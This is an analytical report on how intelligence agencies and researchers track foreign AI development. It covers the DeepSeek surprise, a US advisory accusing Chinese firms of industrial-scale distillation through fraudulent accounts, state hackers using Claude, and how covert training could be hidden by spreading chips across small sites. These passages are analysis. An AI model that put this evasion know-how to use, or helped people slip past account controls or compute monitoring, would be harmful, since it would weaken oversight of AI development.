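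The 2026 edition gives AI more prominence, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). It attributes China's progress to a large pool of talent, extensive data, government funding and partnerships abroad. These are general strengths that were already widely known from news coverage.

Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026. Her prepared remarks, which her office published in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), contain two short paragraphs on AI as a technology. She called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and mentioned no other country in that passage. She named no company, model or laboratory, and gave no estimate of China's computing capacity.

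Even the wording of the main judgement is hard to interpret. The Senate text discusses what would follow "if China does completely overtake the U.S." The next day, Gabbard left that clause out of her House statement (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies think China is likely to completely overtake the U.S., or whether a speechwriter shortened the sentence.

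The Pentagon's yearly report on China is a little more specific. In the December 2025 edition, officials wrote that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap in language models during 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Public test scores had shown the same thing about a year earlier. Members of Congress can read classified versions of such reports, which presumably contain more, but the public versions add almost nothing to what independent researchers publish.

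Other countries' services have published warnings about particular products and threats. In February 2025 South Korea's National Intelligence Service said that DeepSeek's app collected too much personal data and answered some politically sensitive questions differently depending on the language. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, judged in January 2024 that highly capable states were best placed to use AI in advanced cyberattacks. Its assessment sorted attackers into broad groups and did not rank countries' AI programmes. Neither warning helps much to identify who is building frontier models.

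The United States shares much of its intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through an alliance called the Five Eyes. In October 2023 the heads of the five countries' security services appeared together in public for the first time, at Stanford University, to warn about Chinese theft of technology, including AI. The governments don't disclose how much they tell each other about particular Chinese laboratories.

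Public advisories offer a small clue to this cooperation. Agencies from Canada, Japan and New Zealand helped write a 2025 advisory on Chinese hacking, according to GovConExec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks*. But only American agencies signed the September 2026 advisory that accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. That does not mean the allies doubted the accusation, since all the alleged victims were American companies.

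### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and DeepSeek said V3's final training run cost only $5.6 million. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that developers might need far fewer chips than expected.

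Much about DeepSeek was already public. Chinese media had published admiring profiles of it since 2023, the year it was founded, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. Journalists described its aim of building artificial general intelligence and even the size of its new offices. In America, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities several times. DeepSeek had also published technical papers and earlier models, and in November 2024 it released a public preview of its reasoning model.

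Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gave the best-known account of who was surprised by DeepSeek's R1. She said in a conversation (Economy and Zegart, 2025) that the news had surprised markets, investors and the CIA, but not Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed DeepSeek for "a couple of years". That is slightly exaggerated, since DeepSeek was only about 18 months old when R1 appeared, but her main point fits the public record.

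Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told a House committee much the same in April 2025. He said DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known, yet its impact caught Washington off guard (Fist, 2025). Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had been surprised. The Cipher Brief says many leading American AI developers were surprised too, but Elizabeth Economy, Zegart's colleague, recalled a meeting at which people from AI companies were not surprised at all.

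The sharpest criticism came from Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He acknowledged that DeepSeek had surprised the agencies and said they were doing a terrible job of tracking China's progress in AI, according to a report in The Economist summarised by the Greek newspaper To Vima. His view carries extra weight because he sees classified material that Zegart and Fist do not. He also opposes the administration that runs the agencies, but the failure he described began under a Democratic president.

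Zegart's own research shows how much open sources could have revealed. Using AI tools to search the web, her research assistant found detailed information on 201 of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's five papers. More than half had never trained outside China. Only 49 had spent time in the United States, most of them for just a year. DeepSeek had published most of these papers before January 2025, so an agency could have done much of the same work before R1 appeared.

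### Why the agencies may have missed it

The public clues were less useful at the time than they look now, which weakens the simplest explanation, that the agencies made poor use of open sources. The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts could have started with Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, which offers up to 250 million yuan a year ($34.2 million) in vouchers to help developers pay for computing. At DeepSeek's stated cost, that would have paid for about six training runs like V3's. But many other companies in Hangzhou could apply for the same vouchers, and dozens of Chinese start-ups were building language models in 2024. Analysts could not have learned from flattering press profiles which of these companies mattered.

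The technical papers could have done so, but only for readers who understood them. Fist argued that the real problem was a lack of technical staff. When R1 came out, he said, officials had only DeepSeek's own account of what the model could do. He wanted a government team that could predict a foreign model's abilities before its release, and he noted that the people who build frontier models are often in their twenties and almost never work for the government. The median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45.

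The $5.6 million figure shows why expertise mattered. Fist estimates that V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable American models from eight months earlier. He cites an industry average in which the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year, or by a factor of 2.5 in eight months, so DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of about four. A specialist could have told ministers and investors within a day that much of the saving was normal progress, though even a specialist might not have predicted the rest.

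The agencies' priorities also seem to have played a part. The Cipher Brief argues that they still devoted most of their collection and analysis to traditional security threats rather than to economic competition. In October 2024 President Biden had made foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority. This meant watching for spies and thieves, not assessing what a commercial start-up in Hangzhou could build by itself.

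The agencies have a reasonable defence. Nobody outside government knows what they reported in secret, and an analyst may have written a warning that no minister read. Some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. Investors with billions at stake missed the same signs. Fist himself puts DeepSeek's most impressive advances about eight months behind the American frontier, so the agencies had not overlooked a Chinese lead. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence officers also found it hard to consult experts at American companies, because the agencies treated such conversations as foreign intelligence collection and required a long approval process.

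The shortage of technical staff probably best explains the poor response in January 2025, and the choice of priorities probably best explains the lack of a warning. Reading more Chinese websites would have helped only if someone had known what to look for. The defence is persuasive about the agencies' secret knowledge, which outsiders can't assess, but less persuasive about their usefulness, because even if they did know, the warning didn't reach the officials who needed it.

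Huawei had caused a similar surprise less than 18 months earlier, in August 2023, when it began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced chip made by China's SMIC using a 7-nanometre process. American export controls were meant to keep China from producing such chips in quantity, and Fist writes that the phone exposed a gap in Washington's understanding of Chinese manufacturing. Here too there had been a public clue, because in July 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights had taken apart a bitcoin-mining machine and found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip inside.

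The Huawei case is easier to excuse because Huawei kept quiet about the chip until the phone was on sale, whereas DeepSeek published its methods. The bitcoin chip was also small and simple, so it did not show whether SMIC could make a complex phone processor in large numbers. In both cases, however, private analysts had relevant evidence months before senior officials reacted.

### The advisory on distillation

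The agencies' most specific public statement about foreign AI developers is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on 8 September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The three agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on the outputs of American models without permission. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that this extraction was the core of the companies' development strategy.

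The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used and often the skills it sought. For example, they accuse Moonshot of using data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax of using several Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) notes that the advisory is more detailed than earlier American accusations.

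But the agencies published most of the detail as claims without evidence. They released no account records or sample outputs to support their lists and did not explain how they had identified the users. Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the original R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had not come out by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

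The claim about Kimi K3 is possible, though the timing is tight. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University. For about half of those five weeks, a government order kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. Moonshot could hardly have built K3 mainly on Fable's outputs in that time, but it could have used them in the final stages of training. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), mentions one case of illicit distillation involving its most advanced class of models, which is consistent with the accusation.

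It is harder to judge whether distillation is the "core" of these companies' work, because the amount of data from American models doesn't settle the question by itself. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1% of the total. But a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools.

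### How far the advisory rests on company data

American AI companies had already made many of the same accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI told a House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the two companies pushed hard for the government's investigation.

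| Date in 2026 | Who made the accusation | Whom they accused |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax |
| February | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
| April | White House | Foreign groups, mainly in China |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba |
| July | White House | Moonshot AI |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | The four companies above, plus StepFun and Z.ai |

The agencies don't state where their information came from. A list of which customer used which model could come from an AI company's own records, so much of the advisory probably rests on company data. The agencies may have checked that data against intercepted messages or human sources. Their claim that the Chinese government probably knew would be difficult to draw from a company's records, and they show no evidence for it.

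Anthropic said it matched network addresses and patterns in the requests, and its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, expressed "high confidence" in the result, according to Fox News. Microsoft researchers had seen similar activity in 2024, when people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek took large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, and Google later reported attempts to copy Gemini, according to Just Security. Similar reports from several companies are better evidence than a report from one, but these companies compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect their records.

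Not all American technology companies supported a crackdown. In July the heads of several firms, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter urging officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying, according to Caixin Global. These firms have interests of their own, since Nvidia sells chips to developers everywhere and Meta openly uses distillation.

China rejected the advisory the next day. Its commerce ministry called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said that American developers had distilled Chinese models, and it accused Washington of double standards and of using security agencies to serve private commercial interests. The six companies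 did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions, Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. DeepSeek had earlier said that V3's training data came from the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

The ministry's reply does not address the specific lists of models. It calls distillation normal, which is compatible with the companies having done it, and the dispute is partly about whether they had permission. A Chinese specialist told Caixin that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, which may explain why American companies lobbied the government instead of suing. The evidence makes it likely that several Chinese developers trained on American models' outputs on a large scale. There is much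 weaker evidence about how much their success depended on doing so, and the evidence about the Chinese government's role is the weakest.

### AI companies as sources of intelligence

An AI company can learn things about its rivals that no satellite or customs record would show. If a rival laboratory's staff send the company's model thousands of requests about one kind of programming task, the company can see what they are working on and perhaps where their own model is weak. It sees this as it happens, months before the rival publishes a paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are therefore something like private intelligence services, though they collect information only from people who use their products.

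Their reports now cover states as well as companies. Anthropic's September report described a hacking group, which the company linked to Russian state espionage, that had used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Anthropic says it shares such findings with the authorities where appropriate. The case offers only a hint about Russia's own AI. A state-backed group apparently found an American model worth the risk of discovery, but it may have used Russian or downloaded models as well.

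Government assessments already seem to draw on AI companies' reports. Gabbard's main example of AI in cyberattacks was an August 2025 extortion campaign against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. It closely matches a case Anthropic published that month, in which a criminal used Claude against at least 17 organisations. Defense One described the operation as run by China, but Gabbard's published text mentions only "cyber actors". Outsiders could learn far more from Anthropic's report than from the government's.

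Intelligence from AI companies' reports has serious gaps. A developer that runs its own models, or downloads an open-weight one, leaves no record with an American company. Users who succeed in hiding their identity don't appear in the reports either. The companies also decide what to publish, and a finding that a rival is stealing from them helps their case for tighter export controls. In the September reporting period, Anthropic named Xiaomi among seven Chinese laboratories it had acted against, according to ThePrint, but Xiaomi is not among the six named in the government's advisory. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies disagreed, lacked evidence or finished the advisory too early to include it.

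### Reforms since 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agencies to make intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects a priority, as critics had wanted, and to share it with the Energy Department and CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. It also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to keep comparing how quickly rival countries' security services adopt AI. The plan went beyond Biden's focus on theft by covering what foreign developers were building themselves.

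The Cipher Brief had proposed expanding a small office for economic security and emerging technology, under the director of national intelligence, into a full centre with the power to plan collection and deal with companies. Instead, in August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40%, arguing that it had become bloated and duplicated other agencies' work. The cuts did not necessarily reduce spying on AI laboratories, which the CIA and NSA carry out, but they left fewer people to combine the results.

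The government has since built closer ties with AI companies. In an April 2026 memo the White House promised to share intelligence on distillation with them, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). On 5 June a presidential memorandum required agencies to partner with companies to protect American models, Caixin Global reports. These steps address the old reluctance to talk to industry, though their main purpose is to stop theft. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force on AI incidents, gives the director of national intelligence another direct channel to the companies. The State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about distilled Chinese models, according to Dawn.

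Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the April plan would worry Chinese laboratories much. The September advisory went further by naming companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also threatened to sanction Chinese firms whose distillation amounts to intellectual property theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

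Kimi K3 is a rough test of whether the agencies have improved. When R1 appeared in January 2025, officials had to rely on DeepSeek's own claims. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, and that same month the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused it of copying Fable, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CAISI and its British counterpart tested the model themselves. The government now reacts to foreign releases faster and with more expertise. No public evidence shows that it anticipated K3, though any warning from the agencies would probably be classified.

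## Studies of whether a secret AI programme could be detected

No government or research group has publicly tested whether outsiders could find an AI programme that a state was trying to hide. The existing studies are analyses based on the physical properties of data centres, the experience of arms control and the researchers' own judgement.

The closest thing to an experiment is a very small test from 2025, for which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Clymer used sites that were already known, so the test is weak evidence about whether the program could detect a site whose owner had tried to hide it.

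### Ten methods in three groups

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use five alone, by collecting satellite images, tips from insiders, electricity data, customs records and financial records. Three need the other state's permission, because inspectors have to enter data centres, chip factories or developers' offices. The last two depend on built-in chip features that would report a chip's location or send an alert when someone used it for forbidden work.

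A government would not invite inspectors to a covert programme, and most chips already sold have no such features. The search therefore has to begin with the five methods a state can use alone.

| Method | What it could reveal | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Large buildings with heavy cooling | Ordinary data centres, some factories | Small sites |
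| Tips from insiders | A project's purpose and plans | Mistaken or invented reports | Small, closely watched teams |
| Electricity data | Large, steady power use | Bitcoin mines, cold stores | Sites that use a few megawatts |
| Customs records | Unusual imports of chips | Goods in transit, ordinary growth | Chips made at home or imported earlier |
| Financial records | Large payments for hardware | Purchases by cloud companies | Payments inside a government |

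False alarms are a serious problem when using electricity data to look for secret data centres. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do many factories and refrigerated warehouses. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

Suppose a country has 1,000 large buildings with heavy, steady power use, and one of them houses a covert AI project. A method that flags 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give:

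1 × 0.95 ≈ 1 correct alarm

999 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 50 would be correct. If analysts also required an alarm from a second, independent method with the same error rates, about one alarm in four would be correct, but they would miss the real site about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Wasil and colleagues also recommend combining methods, though this helps less if the same secrecy measures defeat both.

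Insiders can explain what a project is for, if they have a reason to come forward. Wasil and colleagues take as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. But an engineer on a secret state project risks far more than a banker, and may have no safe way to contact a foreign government.

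Customs records have revealed shipments of AI chips, but only a small part of the trade. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $17,700 per H100e, that is roughly 760 H100e, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled into China. C4ADS was tracing routes rather than trying to count every chip, and a government with access to confidential records could find more.

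### Are the largest sites too big to hide?

Epoch AI argues in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that a site using around a gigawatt is very hard to keep secret. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, and projects of this size involve many organisations, so vetting everyone is difficult. The outdoor cooling equipment is also easy to see. Epoch AI therefore considers the Manhattan Project, America's secret wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, a poor comparison for AI.

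Scher and Thiergart expect that a state wanting to break an agreement would spread its chips over many sites. In their example, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s uses 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide it. They would rather track the chips from the factory than search for the buildings.

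The two arguments concern sites that differ in power by a factor of more than 150. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sizes in between.

| Site size (H100e) | What an outsider might notice | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power supply and cooling system | Yes, and hiding it would be difficult but not impossible |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment unusual for such a small building | Mostly, unless the owner hides it |
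| 1,000 | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Much less likely |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very unlikely |

The figure of 10,000 is based mainly on Clymer's small test, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A state could plausibly use small sites to hide a project on the scale of Grok 4, but would find it much harder to keep up with the frontier this way. xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, so Scher and Thiergart's example matches the frontier of 2025. But Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could need the equivalent of about 2.5 million. A state would have to split that over 500 sites of 5,000 chips, each with its own staff and power supply.

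The cost of spreading a training run across several sites is uncertain. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, but it had its own very fast network between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an illustration, that a state would accept a cost increase of 30%. Epoch AI expected companies to keep training mostly at single sites until about late 2027, partly because that is simpler. This is weak evidence about a state hiding a programme, because such a state would put up with more inconvenience than a company.

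Detection also depends on timing. Abilene was due to take around two years to build, which gives satellites many chances to photograph it. But once a site with 100,000 H100s is ready, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days at 40% of peak speed, so analysts who needed a month to confirm their suspicions would be too late to stop it. A project that moved into existing buildings would give them even less warning.

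Stricter limits are harder to check from a distance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips) in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The smallest sites that satellites can find fairly reliably are about 600 times larger than that limit. A hidden site with 1,000 H100e could complete a forbidden run in about 15 days, so the ban would depend mostly on chip records, informants and inspections.

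### Tracking the chips instead

Newly made advanced chips are easier to track than new data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make them. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data centres' power in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors who searched for data centres instead of chips would mostly find irrelevant ones.

The weak point in detection is the chips that companies have already sold. Of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million whose owners are known. They think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They take that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which would be ten times what xAI used for Grok 4.

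Two governments could detect more if they opened their records to each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China search for chips together. The group estimates that they would find 98.5%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, write that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that states could declare.

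The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100e at the end of 2025, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in five days. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that a project on the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate depends on how much the project could learn from everyone else's research. A state might also be satisfied with less, such as a very good hacking model.

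Smuggling is a partial test of chip tracking. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is about 1.5% of the world's stock, the same share that the AI Futures Project expects to stay hidden. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since many smuggled chips probably run in ordinary Chinese data centres, where Chinese officials could find them if they wanted to. Still, the scale of smuggling suggests that tracking chips inside a country works poorly without that country's help.

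### Insiders and past secret programmes

The number of people who know a secret is the third assumption in the dispute. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could automate AI research without anyone outside finding out. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists among the common objections that leaks become more likely as more people know. In the simplest model, each insider has the same independent chance, p, of revealing the secret in a given year:

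chance that the secret lasts = (1 − p)^(number of insiders × years)

If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret in a given year, a team of 200 has an 82% chance of keeping it for a year, and a team of 3,000 has a 5% chance. This would strongly support Epoch AI's argument about Abilene if all 3,000 workers knew the secret. However, an electrician may know that a building is a data centre without knowing who will use it or what for.

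The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly the model can fail. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran much of it through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. Western agencies were suspicious, especially after anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The West learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

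The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each of 30,000 insiders has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the model predicts about 30 leaks a year, but Western governments waited some 15 years for a decisive one. The Soviet state could stop its scientists from travelling, punish their families and limit what most of them knew. A closed country today could do some of the same, so the number of people a project would need is much stronger evidence against a secret American project than against a secret North Korean one.

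Western agencies did much better with Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran was secretly building inside a mountain near the city of Qom, discovering it before it began to operate. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the plant, apparently after realising that others knew, and the American, British and French leaders announced it four days later. Inspectors visited the following month. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a similar division of labour as normal, with national intelligence agencies volunteering tips and international inspectors then investigating the suspect site.

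Fordow was easier to detect than a secret AI project would be, for two reasons. Iran was already under heavy suspicion because opponents of its government had exposed another enrichment plant in 2002. Enrichment also needs specialised equipment and can leave traces of uranium that inspectors can sample, whereas the AI chips in a secret site would be the same as millions used in lawful ones. Biopreparat is the closer parallel because its laboratories had a believable civilian purpose.

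### Research that needs almost no hardware

A state could also make progress without a large training run by looking for better algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on some of this work. He cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them took fewer than 8 H100e to develop, an amount that fits in a single server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such server in the world.

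Developers report that many ideas work well in a small test but fail in a large model, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. It would also have to recruit from a small pool without attracting attention. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research.

Eight of the 28 measures Scher lists concern covert projects. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best, and suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Surprise inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand one at short notice at any site in another member state, though no member has ever done so.

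Another measure relies on the need for scale. Inspectors would review the training code on all large, declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory that had found a better algorithm then couldn't use it on those clusters without being discovered, and would be limited to its own hidden chips.

Automation could undo much of this. If AI systems did most of the research, a covert project would need few scientists, so there would be fewer people to recruit as spies and fewer whose absence from their old jobs might be noticed. Investigators would have only the chips to look for, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem.

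### What states could verify within a few years

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, although they start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. They then judge what states could verify today and after five years of serious effort.

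| Agreement | Today | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The largest change is in the rules for data centres. One scheme would put monitoring hardware in each data centre and send its records to a separate facility that both sides had inspected and trusted. Computers there would check whether the data centre's work obeyed the rules without revealing either side's models or data to the other.

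This would verify what happens on chips that a state has agreed to have monitored, but it would not find chips the state had kept back. Harack and colleagues say that a state acting alone can learn only the broad outline of another state's activity. Their forecast is therefore compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that, as the number of chips required falls, the first part of an agreement to fail is finding hidden capacity.

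States have dealt with such a gap before by excluding what was hard to verify. The 1963 test-ban treaty did not cover underground nuclear tests, which would have required intrusive checks, according to a War on the Rocks article on limits for AI. Washington and Beijing might similarly agree on rules for their largest data centres and exclude small sites and weapons. Such an agreement would be easier to verify, but a covert programme could be hidden among the activities it excluded.

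### A deterrence plan that depends on visibility

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. It relies on rival states watching each other without any agreement. If one state tried to dominate by building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

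The threat works only if rivals can tell that a project is becoming dangerous before it succeeds. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold challenged this assumption in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argued that the number of chips is a poor guide to progress, as DeepSeek had shown, and that a breakthrough could come too quickly for spies to report it. A state that misread the signs might also attack a harmless project.

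Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the plan in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They essentially argue that rivals need good enough rather than perfect information. AI companies have many employees and weak defences against foreign spies, and a serious bid for superintelligence would probably need very large data centres.

The reply is convincing about the existence of a large project, since a rival would almost certainly notice a gigawatt site and would probably know who was building it. The reply is less convincing about timing, because satellite images do not show what the chips are doing. A spy in the right team could find out, but American agencies were surprised by DeepSeek even though it published its methods, which suggests that no state should count on having such a spy.

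The threat of sabotage could also make projects harder to detect. A government that expected an attack on its largest data centre would have a reason to spread out its chips and restrict what its researchers knew. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly allow for this by recommending more transparency and inspections between rivals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also let states disrupt a project that breaks the rules, but only under an agreement in which inspectors have already counted the chips. A state would then have better grounds for an attack than a guess about what a building contains, but it would have to let its rival's inspectors into its own data centres.

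## Military, classified and unreleased AI

Armies buy much of their AI from private companies, so they have to publish some of what they want. Most public evidence about military AI in China and the United States comes from these procurement documents. There is less evidence about classified projects and models that companies use only internally, and most of it comes from insiders or the developers.

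### What the Chinese military asks to buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) posts requests for proposals, which describe what a unit needs, and award notices, which name the winning supplier. It does so partly to attract companies that have never worked for the military. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from CSET at Georgetown University, examined contracts from 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined award notices, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined requests for proposals. Costello, at the data company WireScreen, searched government and military records for American chips for *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026).

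| Study | Documents | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 343 AI contracts, from over 66,000 records | 2020 | AI was a small fraction of purchases |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices | 2023 to 2024 | 1,560 organisations won contracts |
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 requests | 2023 to 2024 | Experiments in every area of warfare |
| Costello | Over 3,800 records | 2019 to 2025 | A network of 374 companies supplied or sought chips |

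Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to find the AI-related requests, and the model also translated them. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the original Chinese. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others asked for tools to find American ships and submarines or to make deepfakes. Most requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes. The researchers could not tell whether any of the projects worked or whether the PLA adopted the results.

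The sums in the award notices are also small. The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. Even if the PLA had spent all of it on AI chips at $17,700 per H100e, the price in the largest alleged smuggling case, it would have bought about 30,000 H100e, well under half the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The public notices therefore contain no sign of a military project to train a frontier model.

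Such a project could still exist, because the studies leave out classified contracts. An earlier CSET study counted nearly 2,000 classified PLA contracts between March and December 2020, according to Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army*. Any of them could have concerned AI.

The notices are better evidence about suppliers. In the study by McFaul and colleagues, state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing defence ties took 11 of the top 15 places. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, almost three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those were founded after 2010. An analyst who watched only China's traditional arms makers would miss most of these suppliers.

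Military units also ask for well-known commercial models by name. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 request for a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks and defence) that would work with DeepSeek's models. In August 2025 another unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation and flight path analysis.

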